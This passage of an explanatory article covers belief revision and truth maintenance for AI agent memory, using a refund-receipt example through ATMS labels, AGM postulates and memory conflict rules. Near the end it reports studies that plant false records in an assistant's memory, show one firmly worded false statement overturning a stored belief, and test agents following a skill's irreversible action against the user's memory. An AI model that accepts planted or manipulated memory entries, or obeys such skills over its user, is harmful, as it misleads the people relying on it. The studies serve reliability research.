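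A later version of He and colleagues' paper supports part of this explanation. On a test with longer conversations, they separated questions whose evidence had later been revised from those whose evidence still stood. Across five language models, their system scored 0.249 on the revised group, and ordinary retrieval of relevant passages scored 0.202. On the other group, their system scored 0.347 and retrieval scored 0.353, so tracking reasons helped only when the evidence had been revised.

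The later version also reports a much larger gain on a test in which newer facts replaced 35 to 40 percent of older ones. On questions that required combining several facts, GPT-4o answered 13 percent correctly with ordinary retrieval and 74 percent with the new system. Most of that gain came from following links between facts to find the relevant ones. Removing the outdated facts while keeping ordinary retrieval raised accuracy only to about 30 percent.

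In the refund case, the agent could probably notice a correction in the same chat easily. An investigator who later finds only "eligible" in the file would need the recorded reason to learn that the decision relied on a date the shop no longer accepts.

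## Keeping alternative readings open

Doyle's system has to withdraw 17 May and relabel everything that depends on it to work out what would follow if the receipt's date were 11 May. De Kleer designed his assumption-based system to avoid this. It stores each statement with the assumptions under which the statement holds, so it can keep both dates and everything that follows from each.

### Labels made of assumptions

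The refund needs three assumptions:

- A: the date on the receipt is 17 May.
- B: the date on the receipt is 11 May.
- C: the receipt belongs to this customer.

An environment is a set of assumptions, such as {A, C}. This system labels each statement with a list of environments instead of Doyle's IN or OUT. The statement holds when every assumption in at least one of its environments holds. "Eligible" needs both the later date (A) and the right customer (C), so its label is {{A, C}}. A receipt can't have two dates, so {A, B} is a nogood, a set of assumptions that can't all hold together.

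Suppose the shop also gives a 30-day warranty that runs from the date on the receipt and covers the kettle whoever bought it. The store then holds these labels:

| Statement | Label |
|---|---|
| The customer claimed on 12 June | {{ }} |
| Eligible | {{A, C}} |
| Too late for a refund | {{B, C}} |
| Warranty active | {{A}} |

The claim date is a premise, so it holds without any assumptions. The store can contain both "eligible" and "too late for a refund" because no consistent set of assumptions supports both.

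De Kleer's system keeps four properties true of every label:

- It is consistent: no environment in it contains a nogood.
- It is sound: the statement follows from each environment. {A} can't be in the label of "eligible", because the date alone doesn't show whose receipt it is.
- It is complete: any consistent set of assumptions from which the statement follows contains one of the environments in the label.
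- It is minimal: no environment in it contains another.

As in Doyle's system, the labels are only as good as the recorded justifications.

### Updating a label

Suppose the customer now sends her bank statement, which puts the purchase on 15 May or later as long as the payment took no longer than usual to appear. Call that last assumption D. When the inference engine reports this second reason for "eligible", the system updates the labels:

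1. It takes one environment from the label of each statement that the new justification uses and merges them, and it does this for every possible choice. The bank statement is a premise and D has the label {{D}}, so the only result is {D}.
2. It adds the result to the existing label, which gives {{A, C}, {D}}. It then removes any environment that contains a nogood or another environment in the label.
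3. If the label has changed, it repeats these steps for each statement that depends on this one. Otherwise it stops.
4. If the conclusion is a contradiction, its environments become nogoods, and the system deletes every environment that contains one of them from all labels.

Step 3 reaches the customer summary, which gives the purchase date as 17 May and describes the customer as eligible. The merged environments are {A, C} and {A, C, D}. The system drops the second because it contains the first, so the summary keeps the label {{A, C}}.

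Step 4 applies when the inference engine finds that a purchase on 11 May conflicts with one on 15 May or later. Merging {B, C} with {D} gives a new nogood, {B, C, D}. A letter that called the customer eligible and gave the purchase date as 11 May would now have an empty label, because both of its candidates, {A, B, C} and {B, C, D}, contain nogoods.

Circular reasons need no special check. If two statements support only each other, neither receives an environment, so both labels stay empty.

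### Discarding a date without recomputing the rest

Suppose an employee rejects the reading of 17 May, which discards A. "Eligible" still holds if the remaining assumptions include every assumption in at least one of its environments. Without the bank statement, the shop is left with C, or with B and C if it accepts 11 May instead. "Eligible" then no longer holds, because neither set includes {A, C}. If the shop has the bank statement, C and D remain, and "eligible" still holds because they include {D}.

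The labels don't change, and the inference engine doesn't have to rederive anything. If the employee takes back her judgment, the system repeats the test with A included. De Kleer's program stores each environment as a row of bits, one for each assumption, which makes the test very fast. The survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) lists the ability to answer this kind of what-if question among the main advantages of his design.

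If the shop is certain that 17 May is wrong, it can record {A} as a nogood. The system then deletes the environments that contain A and keeps the others.

Withdrawing a justification is much harder. The system may have used it to find a nogood, and removing that nogood could require restoring deleted environments to any label. De Kleer therefore advises attaching a separate assumption to anything the system might withdraw. For example, if the shop might change its 30-day limit, the limit should be an assumption rather than a premise.

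### Attaching probabilities to the assumptions

Labels show which assumptions would make the customer eligible, but not how likely she is to be eligible. In *Combining Symbolic and Numeric Approaches to Uncertainty Management*, D'Ambrosio (1987) attached a number to each assumption and calculated a number for a conclusion only when a program requested it. Leaving the bank statement aside, A has probability 0.92 and C has 0.95. If A and C are independent, the probability of "eligible" is 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.874, the same as before. "Warranty active" depends only on A, so its probability is 0.92.

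The labels are most useful when two conclusions rest on the same evidence. For "eligible and warranty active", the system merges {A, C} with {A} and gets {A, C}. A program with only the two final numbers would probably multiply them and count the date twice.

| Claim | Label | Probability from the label | Treating the conclusions as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | {{A, C}} | 0.874 | 0.804 |
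| At least one holds | {{A}} | 0.92 | 0.990 |

The second mistake is more dangerous. If the shop paid when either the refund or the warranty applied, it would stop checking because 0.990 is above its threshold of 0.985, even though the payment would still depend on a single reading with probability 0.92.

D'Ambrosio also suggested replacing one assumption's number with an extreme value to see how much depends on that assumption. Setting A to 1 raises "eligible" only to 0.95, so the shop would still have to check whose receipt it is before paying, no matter how sharp a new photograph was.

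D'Ambrosio's method drops environments that contain others and treats the rest as independent unless they exclude each other. This gives the wrong probability when environments partly overlap. Suppose a loyalty card number on the receipt gives a second way to identify the customer (assumption E, with probability 0.9). The label of "eligible" becomes {{A, C}, {A, E}}. Its correct probability is 0.92 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.1), or about 0.915, but treating the two environments as independent gives 0.978. D'Ambrosio recognized the problem and was looking for better ways to combine such environments.

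His system also uses numbers from Dempster-Shafer theory instead of ordinary probabilities, so evidence can leave some belief uncommitted. For instance, the pair [1/4, 2/3] means support of 1/4 for a statement and 1/3 against it, with the remaining 5/12 undecided. The receipt example leaves nothing undecided, so ordinary probabilities are enough.

Current agents can use labels of this kind too. *AutoResearch* (2026), a system that automates research, records each set of evidence that would be sufficient for a claim. Its documentation equates these sets with de Kleer's labels.

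### Keeping only the numbers

*Towards a General-Purpose Belief Maintenance System* (Falkenhainer, 1986) describes a simpler design. It extends Doyle's network by giving each statement one number for the support in its favor and another for the support against it. When support for the date changes, the system subtracts the date's old contribution to each conclusion and adds the new one. It can stop passing changes along once they fall below 0.001. A statement counts as true when its support exceeds a chosen threshold.

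This method needs only two numbers per statement, however many reasons there are, but it doesn't record which evidence the statements share. To find the support for two statements together, the system adds their individual supports and subtracts 1. "Eligible" has support 0.87 and "warranty active" has 0.92, so together they get 0.87 + 0.92 − 1 = 0.79, compared with 0.874 from the labels. The rule is cautious because it allows for the worst case, in which the two statements are never wrong at the same time.

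Separate reasons for the same statement increase its support. If two copies of one reading each gave the date a support of 0.92, the combined support would be 1 − 0.08², or about 0.994. Falkenhainer noticed that adding a shortcut between the first and last statements in a chain of reasoning raises support for the last one, even though the shortcut contains no new evidence. He also had to ban circular support, because a statement could otherwise increase its own support.

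Agents that exchange conclusions can lose track of the evidence those conclusions share. In *Distributed Belief Revision*, Malheiro, Oliveira and Jennings gave each agent its own assumption-based system but chose not to send labels with shared facts. An agent that receives and believes such a fact records it as a new assumption. If one agent sent "eligible" and another sent "warranty active", the payment agent could not tell that both depend on the same date.

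### When the number of combinations grows

A set of n assumptions has 2ⁿ possible environments, so the refund's first three assumptions allow only eight. De Kleer considered his system practical even with 1,000 assumptions, because it never lists every environment and small nogoods often rule out most of them at once.

But Ngair and Provan (1992) showed in *Focusing ATMS Problem-Solving* that a single label can still become enormous. Suppose the customer's file has 20 uncertain fields with two readings each, and the system counts the file as complete when every field has a value, which either reading supplies. The label of "complete" then needs an environment for every way of choosing one reading per field, which is 2²⁰, or just over a million. The file is complete whichever readings are right, but the basic system cannot record that one of the two readings for each field must be right.

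Limiting both the number of statements each justification may use and the length of the chains solves this, but few interesting problems fit within those limits. Neither limit is enough alone. If only the number of statements is limited, a long chain of short justifications can still produce the same label.

Keeping the number of assumptions small, or ignoring environments with more than a certain number of them, works better. Ngair and Provan's own method gives each assumption a weight and builds the lowest-weight environments first. Adding an assumption never lowers an environment's weight, so the program can drop anything over the current limit without missing a lower-weight environment later. In a test with 16 pairs of alternatives, a run without an effective limit ran out of memory after about 100 minutes. When one member of each pair had a weight of 1 and the other had a weight of 100,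 the program found a lowest-weight environment for every statement in under 0.2 seconds.

For the customer's file, more likely readings could be given lower costs. The labels would then be complete only up to the cost limit, so an empty label might mean that a statement had only unlikely reasons supporting it. Calculating exact probabilities from large labels is also very slow in the worst case, and Ngair and Provan warn that the independence assumption it requires may be unrealistic.

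### Planning for the most likely states

A recent robot planner limits the number of alternatives by probability. Azran and Keren (2026), in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, define a minimal belief set as the smallest set of possible states whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. For the receipt, at a threshold of 0.85, the set contains only the most likely state, 17 May with the right customer, which has probability 0.874. At 0.90, the set also includes 11 May with the right customer, which brings the total to 0.95. At 0.99, it also includes 17 May with the wrong customer.

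The robot's planner looks for a plan that works in every state in the set. In one of the paper's examples, a robot is putting away milk, and its vision model gives a 60 percent probability that the top shelf is clear and 95 percent that the bottom shelf is. If the robot accepted the likelier answer for each shelf, it might choose the top one and knock over a jar. A plan that had to work whether or not the top shelf was clear would use the bottom one. In the refund case, no plan works in both states, because paying and refusing are each wrong in one of them, so the shop has to check.

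The planner multiplies the probabilities of separate facts, removes impossible combinations and rescales the rest. Azran and Keren give an example of three facts with probabilities of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, where exactly one of the first two must be true. Multiplication puts 0.46 of the total probability on combinations that break this rule. After rescaling, the state where only the second and third facts are true has probability 0.7, and the state where only the first and third are true has 0.2, so these two states are enough to cover 0.8 of the total probability.

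The program avoids listing every state by starting with the most likely one and changing one fact at a time, always examining the most likely state it hasn't yet tried. In tests, it typically visited fewer than 160 states, although the number can grow exponentially in the worst case.

Tests of the planner used simulated scenes, with GPT-4.1 as the vision model. For each scene, the planner searched for the largest share of probability that a single plan could cover.

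| Task | Single best guess | Leaving doubtful facts open | Minimal belief set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging blocks | 16.7% | 16.8% | 32.6% |
| Sorting groceries | 70.7% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Most of the improvement with blocks also depended on detailed rules about which states are possible. With looser rules, success fell by 16.2 points, to about the same level as the single best guess. But the detailed rules weren't enough by themselves, since the method in the middle column was still 15.7 points behind when it used them.

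Azran and Keren assume that facts are independent given the image, but acknowledge that this is probably false, since glare or a blocked view can affect several facts at once. The chosen share therefore measures the probability the system assigns to the set, which may differ from how often the set contains the true state. With GPT-4.1, the two figures differed by at most 0.11 for shares between 0.90 and 0.99. That might be good enough for household robots, but a gap of 0.11 would matter to a shop that stops checking at 0.985.

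### Looking again before accepting

A robot can also postpone acceptance until it has gathered more evidence. In Wu and Yu's *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (2025), the planner treats a fact as true if its probability is above 0.7 and as false if it is below 0.3. If a fact that matters to the plan falls in between, the robot moves its camera closer or pushes an obstacle aside, then estimates the probabilities again.

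Each extra look reduced uncertainty by about 29 percent on average. At that rate, an uncertainty of 0.5 falls to 0.36 after one look and 0.25 after two, which is low enough for the planner to proceed. Extra looks would help less if they all had the same error, as with the tracker that had the same glare in every frame.

In Wu and Yu's simulated test, a robot stacked household objects correctly in 44 of 50 trials when it could look again and in 39 of 50 when it couldn't, which is only weak evidence that looking again helps. In their other tests, the robot did about equally well with any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8. They also derive an optimal threshold of 0.73, but their formula gives about 0.21 with the values they fitted, so the tested range is a better guide.

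If a plan needs five independent facts that each only just reach 0.7, the chance that all five are true is about 0.17. Wu and Yu use this calculation as a baseline, then adjust the confidences for known relationships between facts. For example, a block can't be clear if another block is on top of it.

A threshold near 0.7 would also be far too low for the refund, where even 0.874 was not enough to justify paying.

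### When the alternatives are worth keeping

De Kleer noted that his system suits tasks that need every solution and does extra work when one is enough. If the shop checks the till record before paying, it only needs to store the two dates and their probabilities until the answer arrives. A full assumption-based system becomes more useful when the refund, the warranty and the customer summary all depend on the same uncertain date.

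The system also rarely needs to keep every alternative. If the two readings of a field lead to the same decisions, the system can accept the more likely one and store its probability. In a file with 20 uncertain fields, perhaps only five have readings that would change a decision. Keeping both readings of only those five leaves 32 combinations to consider instead of about a million.

If the system has kept 11 May open as a possible date, it can work out what follows as soon as the till record turns up. But that saves the shop money only if the shop hasn't already paid.

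## Choosing which belief to give up

The refund system has accepted that the customer bought her kettle on 17 May, and then an employee finds a till record dated 11 May. One purchase can't have two dates, so the system has to give something up. It could reject the date taken from the photograph, or it could conclude that the till record belongs to another sale. Neither logic nor a basic truth maintenance system determines which it should do. SNeBR, a program Shapiro describes, listed the assumptions behind a contradiction and let the user choose which to give up.

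### Adding, removing and revising

The standard theory of this choice is the one that Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985, called AGM after their initials. It represents what a reasoner accepts as a belief set K, which includes everything that follows logically from its own statements. In symbols, K = Cn(K), where Cn stands for "the logical consequences of". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out three operations on such a set:

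- Expansion, K + p, adds p and whatever then follows, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other beliefs that p no longer follows.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes enough old beliefs to avoid a contradiction.

The Levi identity, which takes its name from Isaac Levi, builds revision out of the other two:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here ¬p means "not p". To revise its beliefs with "bought on 11 May", the system first gives up "didn't buy on 11 May". That statement follows from the photograph's date, 17 May, so the system must give up that date too. It can then add 11 May without contradiction.

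AGM doesn't prescribe a procedure. It lists conditions, or postulates, that a rational change of belief should meet. There are six basic ones for revision:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result includes everything that follows from it |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The result includes the new statement |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | Revision adds only p and what follows from p and the old beliefs |
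| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p contradicts nothing, every old belief stays |
| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is | The result has no contradiction unless p is one |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of p makes no difference |

Contraction has close counterparts to most of these. For example, its version of Success requires p to be gone afterwards, unless p is a logical truth. It also has a postulate of its own, Recovery, which is meant to prevent needless losses:

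K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

In words, removing a belief and then adding it back restores everything.

### One contraction with two results

Suppose the system has accepted both the date and the account match, and now has to stop accepting that both are right. It can give up either one and keep the other, and both choices satisfy all the basic postulates for contraction. It could also give up both and keep only the belief that at least one of them is right.

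Gärdenfors proposed making such choices with a ranking called epistemic entrenchment. A belief ranks higher the more useful it is in inquiry and deliberation, and the reasoner gives up the lowest-ranked beliefs first. A law of nature would normally outrank a single observation. Under his rules, "p and q" has the same rank as the lower of p and q. If the match outranks the date, "both are right" has the same rank as the date, and the system gives up the date. If the match and the date rank equally, it gives up both.

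Entrenchment follows different rules from probability. The probability of "both are right" is 0.874, which is lower than the probability of either part, but its entrenchment equals that of the less entrenched part. A designer could still use confidence scores to rank the individual facts.

AGM doesn't specify where the ranking comes from. *From Doyle to AGM* lists this among the main obstacles to building working systems. Shapiro mentions a practical approach by Ehrlich, who sorted statements into categories and ranked the categories. A shop could rank its own policies above till records, and till records above a model's readings of photographs. This ranking would settle the conflict over the kettle in favor of 11 May.

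Shapiro also draws a simpler rule from AGM's aim of losing as little as possible, which is to remove the belief whose removal would require removing the fewest others. He knew of no truth maintenance system that did this, and it would be a dangerous rule for an agent. By the time the till record turns up, the eligibility decision, the customer summary and a warranty reminder may all depend on 17 May, while nothing depends on 11 May yet. The system would then keep the wrong date because more conclusions already depended on it.

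### Removing a belief and putting it back

Recovery is the most disputed postulate. In one counterexample from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells him that the book is a novel, so he stops believing that she had any children. He then learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Under Recovery, he must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although his only source for that was the novel.

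The same thing could happen with the receipt. When an employee rejects the photograph, the system gives up the belief that the customer bought the kettle on 17 May, and even the belief that she bought it in May. A bank statement then shows that she did buy it in May. Under Recovery, the system must also go back to believing that she bought it on 17 May. The original belief set was logically closed, so it also contained "if she bought it in May, she bought it on 17 May". Recovery requires the system to keep that odd conditional, which, together with the belief that she bought the kettle in May, implies that she bought it on 17 May.

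Sven Ove Hansson replied by applying the changes to a belief base, a set that holds only statements with independent standing. The base contains "Bought 17 May" but not the odd conditional, which only follows from that statement and disappears with it. When the bank statement arrives, the system learns only that the purchase was in May. Hansson replaced Recovery with the postulate of Relevance, which allows a contraction to remove a statement only if it helps to imply the one being given up.

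Attempts to drop Recovery while keeping closed belief sets have been less successful. The leading candidate, severe withdrawal, can link unrelated beliefs. Suppose a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under severe withdrawal, there is at least one of these beliefs that she couldn't give up without also giving up the other.

Belief bases also explain how two memory stores that agree now can disagree after the same correction. Suppose both contain "bought 17 May", but the first also contains "eligible" and the second also contains "eligible exactly if bought on 13 May or later". The same conclusions follow from both. If each store then changes only the date, to 11 May, the first still contains "eligible", while "not eligible" follows from the second. An agent that writes its conclusions to memory as plain facts creates the first kind of store.

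*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes Kumiho, a commercial agent memory designed around belief bases. When a belief changes, Kumiho creates a new version, moves a pointer to it, and keeps the old version in storage. Park rejects Recovery and proves that the design satisfies Relevance and all the basic revision postulates except Closure. The program passed all 49 automated tests of these properties, which shows that it changes beliefs in an orderly way but not that the new beliefs are true.

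### Does a belief need a recorded reason?

Suppose the shop gave double loyalty points on 17 May, and the system concluded that the customer had earned some. The till record then shows that her purchase was on 11 May. This doesn't contradict the conclusion that she earned extra points, because she might have bought something else on the 17th, but the system no longer has any reason to believe it.

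Under a foundations theory, a reasoner should hold a belief only while it has a satisfactory reason for it, so it must give up the points. Doyle's truth maintenance system works this way. Under a coherence theory, a reasoner can keep a belief as long as it fits with the rest, and should change as little as possible. AGM is usually counted as a coherence theory, and its postulates allow the reasoner to keep the points. A belief base falls in between, since its derived statements need support but its entries don't.

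Gärdenfors argued for coherence in 1990 on the grounds that keeping track of the reasons for every belief takes a lot of effort, and that people often hold on to beliefs after forgetting or losing the reasons for them. He thought that entrenchment could serve the same purpose where reasons do matter. Another argument for coherence is that agents' records of reasons are often incomplete, as described earlier, so a system that dropped every belief without a recorded reason could lose many true ones.

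Doyle replied in 1992 that the two approaches differ less than Gärdenfors supposed, since a system that records reasons can also be designed to minimize change. He also argued that an entrenchment ranking detailed enough to recover the reasons would take at least as much work to maintain as the reasons themselves. Doyle's case is stronger for the refund system, because storing a reason takes few resources and how people forget is a poor guide to how software should work. The system should withdraw the points because their only recorded reason has failed. Gärdenfors's caution makes more sense for a belief whose reasons the system never recorded, and the system could mark that belief for review instead of dropping it.

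### When the new information may be wrong

The Success postulate requires a reasoner to accept whatever it has just learned. *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (2021) explains that this setting treats new information as "correct beyond any doubt", while older beliefs may be mistaken. That is a bad assumption for a model's outputs, because the result then depends on the order in which evidence arrives. The system ends up with 11 May if the photograph comes before the till record, but if the order is reversed, it ends up with 17 May and pays.

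Even a good source may not justify a full revision. Suppose a till lookup gives the wrong date one time in 50, and that a wrong lookup always gives the other of the two dates. Starting from the photograph's 0.92 for 17 May, a till record of 11 May gives

P(11 May) = (0.08 × 0.98) / (0.08 × 0.98 + 0.92 × 0.02) ≈ 0.81

If the match is certain, paying now has an expected loss of about 162 and refusing about 4, so the shop shouldn't pay without further evidence. But a probability of 0.81 is too low to accept 11 May as a fact at the refund threshold, let alone to accuse the customer of fraud. The system should give up 17 May without accepting 11 May, which is a contraction rather than a revision.

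Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, developed a theory without Success. The designer specifies a set C of credible statements, and the reasoner revises only by those:

K ? p = K ∗ p if p is in C, and K ? p = K otherwise

*Credibility-Limited Base Revision* extends the idea to belief bases. In Makinson's related proposal, screened revision, the reasoner protects a core of beliefs and rejects anything that contradicts them. Selective revision accepts only part of a report. For example, if an employee reports that a till record dated 11 May exists and that it belongs to this sale, the system could accept that the record exists and leave open whether it belongs to this sale.

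The theory doesn't determine which statements are credible, so the designer still needs calibrated probabilities or some knowledge of the sources. Rejecting a report also leaves the beliefs unchanged, so weak evidence never accumulates. Suppose three independent reports of 11 May arrive, each five times as likely if that date is right as if 17 May is. After one report, 17 May is still 2.3 times as probable as 11 May. Together, the three would raise the probability of 11 May to about 0.92. A system that rejected them one at a time and kept no record would still hold 17 May after all three. A system should therefore store rejected reports and count them when the next one arrives.

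### Corrections and changes in the world

All of this assumes that the old and new information describe the same state of the world. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguished revision, which corrects beliefs about an unchanged world, from update, which follows a change in the world. Suppose a woman knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If a friend tells her there is a book, she can conclude that there is no magazine. If the friend says that someone has just put a book there, she can't tell whether there is also a magazine.

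Katsuno and Mendelzon also suggested attaching a time to each statement. The woman starts with ⟨exactly one of book and magazine, t₁⟩. Revision adds ⟨book, t₁⟩, so there was no magazine at t₁. Update adds ⟨book, t₂⟩, which doesn't determine which of the two was there at t₁.

The till record should lead the system to revise its earlier belief, because the customer never bought the kettle on 17 May and was never eligible. If the system treated the record as a change in the world, it would wrongly leave the June decision standing. Suppose instead the shop cuts its refund period to 14 days on 1 July. The 30-day limit was correct in June, so refunds paid under it remain valid, but the system would count them as mistakes if it treated the new limit as a correction.

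A new statement alone may not be enough to determine which operation to apply. In an example from *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, a database lists Table 7 in Office 1, then receives a statement that the table is in Office 2. Either someone moved the table or the old entry was wrong.

Some agent memory systems treat every contradiction as a change in the world. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory service that stores when each fact was true and, separately, when the system recorded it. If a new fact contradicts an old one, the service ends the old fact's validity when the new one's begins. This is right when a customer moves house, but not when an employee has misspelled the customer's address. According to *ATOM* (2025), a paper on a competing system, Zep's engine uses the time it observed a statement as the start of the statement's validity.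 If so, a misspelled address corrected on 20 June would be recorded as valid until that day. The service's two sets of dates could instead show that the system once held the misspelled address but that it was never valid.

Two statements that seem to conflict can both be true. For example, a customer may have one address for deliveries and another for bills. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate case and warns against using one "newest-wins rule" for all conflicts.

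### Newest, most confident or most authoritative

Keeping the newer of two conflicting beliefs is nevertheless a common rule. Rasmussen and colleagues write that their engine "consistently prioritizes new information". *FadeMem* (2026) describes a less strict version, which weakens the older memory instead of discarding it. The more time separates the two memories, the more the older one is weakened, up to a limit. Two conflicting statements from the same afternoon would therefore keep almost equal strength.

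*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) compared several rules on 60 short invented scenarios. In each, a series of statements, some of them false, gave values for one attribute, and the memory had to supply the current value. The rule based on confidence used a model to judge how sure each statement sounded, so "confirmed" counted for more than "maybe".

| Scenario | Newest wins | Most frequent wins | Weighted by confidence |
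|---|---|---|---|
| Stable fact with some false statements | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Reliable and unreliable statements conflict | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| Clean change | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Recent change | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| True value hedged, false value stated firmly | 42% | 50% | 0% |

Keeping the newest statement fails when that statement is a mistake. For instance, an agent might reread the blurred photograph after the till record has arrived and replace the correct date with 17 May. Keeping the value with the most mentions fails after a recent change, because the outdated value has had more time to accumulate them.

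The perfect scores for confidence are less impressive than they look, because Singh wrote the first four groups so that confident statements were usually true. In part of LoCoMo, the set of long conversations, facts seldom conflicted, and replacing Singh's probabilistic rule with the newest-wins rule did not lower accuracy. A language model judged 72.5 percent of answers correct with the newest-wins rule and 69.6 percent with the full system.

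Confidence is also easy to fake. In a simulation, one firmly worded false statement was enough to overturn a belief that four trusted statements supported. Singh therefore limited each statement's weight to the trust level of its source:

weight = min(trust in the source, confidence of the wording)

With the source's trust set at 0.2, even 50 false statements couldn't change the belief. But the limit also blocked true corrections. When correct statements came from a source with trust 0.3, average accuracy on the conflict scenarios fell from 100 to 54 percent. Similarly, a shop that always trusted its till over its customers would reject a customer's true correction whenever a cashier had attached the wrong record to a sale.

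*Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) describes such a rule for teams of agents. Other things being equal, the rule prefers shared team memories to individual ones, then valid memories to outdated ones, then newer memories to older ones. This works badly if an individual agent has noticed an error that the team has missed. *LatticeMind* (2026) compares evidence first, then recency, and uses a language model only to break a tie. It keeps the losing value and marks it as contested or superseded, so a later step can still find 11 May if the system chose 17 May.

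If a designer sets no rule for which belief to give up, the outcome depends heavily on the model. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested conflicts between a user's stored memory and a skill, which is a set of written instructions for an agent's task. In some cases, the skill required an irreversible action that the memory prohibited. Among runs with a clear outcome, Llama-3.3-70B followed the skill 97 percent of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 28 percent.

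Sometimes nothing in memory can settle a conflict, and the agent has to ask. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested models on a benchmark of such conflicts and found that their main weakness was in seeking clarification. The refund agent could ask the customer for the receipt number, which would show whether the till record is hers.

### A rule that resists corrections

A chatbot that accepts every correction will also accept false ones. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, tested a rule that takes account of both the old belief and outside evidence. When a user contradicts a stored belief b, the system accepts the correction if

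confidence in b < 0.75, or a retrieved document supports the correction

Otherwise it keeps b and logs the refusal. Its confidence is either the average probability the model assigned to the words of its answer or how often repeated answers agreed, whichever is lower.

If the refund system held 17 May with confidence 0.92, it would resist an employee who simply said 11 May. It would accept the correction if it could retrieve the till record, which is sensible. But when the system holds a belief with confidence below 0.75, an unsupported correction can overturn it even if a document supports the belief. If the system had read 11 May with confidence 0.70, the customer could change it to 17 May just by saying so, even with the till record available. Cochinescu acknowledges this gap. The system stores an accepted correction with confidence 0.85, so it would then resist any further correction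 without a supporting document, including one from a customer who realized she had given the wrong date.

The test used a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 60 facts about countries and their capitals. Half of the simulated users' corrections were false.

| Stored belief | True corrections accepted | False corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The system held a different value | 12 of 27 | 19 of 131 |
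| The system held no value | 93 of 93 | 62 of 62 |

When the system held a different value, it accepted 44 percent of true corrections and 15 percent of false ones. The difference between these rates depended mainly on the document store, which covered 34 of the 60 countries and was out of date for one of them. Cochinescu notes that a store with different coverage would change the result. When the system held no value, the rule accepted everything.

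Without a relevant document, the rule depends only on the model's confidence, which can be high for a wrong answer. The model gave one outdated capital an average word probability of 0.94. When word probability alone determined how firmly the system answered, the AUROC was 0.41, compared with 0.66 for agreement between repeated answers. Sixty facts are too few to show that 0.41 is worse than chance. If the model also repeated the outdated capital consistently and no document covered that country, the system would reject a user's correct answer.

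## How an accepted error spreads

Suppose the refund system has accepted 17 May and nobody has yet found the till record dated 11 May. The wrong date can spread from its database field by four routes:

- Reuse: the system takes the date as a premise and concludes that the customer is eligible for a refund.
- Summary: the system condenses her file to "eligible for a refund" and drops the date, the photograph and the 0.92.
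- Behavior: the shop pays and logs a successful refund. An agent that later studies the log writes a new rule that faded receipts are safe to pay without a check.
- Other agents: a fraud-screening agent reads the summary and records "valid receipt" in its own memory.

When a system reuses the date to draw a conclusion, it can record that the conclusion depends on the date, as Doyle's network does. The new rule about faded receipts has no such record, so a search for everything that depends on 17 May would miss it.

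### A simple model of the spread

Zhang and Li, who built ConsistencyGate, warn that false facts in memory compound over an agent's run. How fast they do so depends mainly on how often the system uses a false record and how often each use passes the error on. Let k be the average number of new records that draw on each existing one, and q the probability that a new record repeats the error. One false record then leads to an average of R = kq false records at the next step, R² at the step after that, and so on. Over n steps, the expected total is

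E = R + R² + … + Rⁿ = R(1 − Rⁿ) / (1 − R)

or simply n if R = 1.

| Reuse k | Probability q | R | Errors after 1 step | After 4 steps | After 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 12.2 | 73.9 |

The total never exceeds R/(1 − R) when R is below 1, however long the chain, but it grows exponentially when R is above 1. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses the same threshold for teams of agents and calls R a reproduction number, as epidemiologists do for infections.

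The model assumes that k and q are the same at every step, that each new record draws on at most one false one, that nobody corrects anything, and that every error is a copy of the first. Exponential growth can't last in a real store, because new records soon draw on several false ones, and the model counts each of these new records more than once. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), which models how agents in a team adopt a falsehood, also includes a decay rate for forgetting, self-correction and outside checks. If corrections removed a share δ of false records before their next use, R would become kq(1 − δ). In the last row of the table, corrections would have to remove more than a third of the false records to bring R below 1.

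### False records that look like evidence

*MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an assistant repeats errors in its memory of conversations that contain both text and pictures. In one example, a record labels a photograph of a wallflower as frangipani. When the user asks which photos show frangipani, the assistant finds the record, cites it and returns the photograph of the wallflower.

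The researchers chose questions that the assistant had answered correctly. For each one, they planted one error in the records the assistant needed, replayed the rest of the conversation, including every later merging of records, and asked the question again. Any change to a memory can alter what a model does later, so they also ran a control in which they reordered the sentences of the same records without changing any facts.

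| Planted error | Cases | Still in memory at the end | Wrong answers | Wrong answers in the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 133 | 80% | 45% | 2% |
| Missing fact | 130 | 65% | 28% | 3% |

When a planted wrong value led to a wrong answer, the assistant cited the altered record 97 percent of the time. Anyone who checked the citation would have found a record that agreed with the answer.

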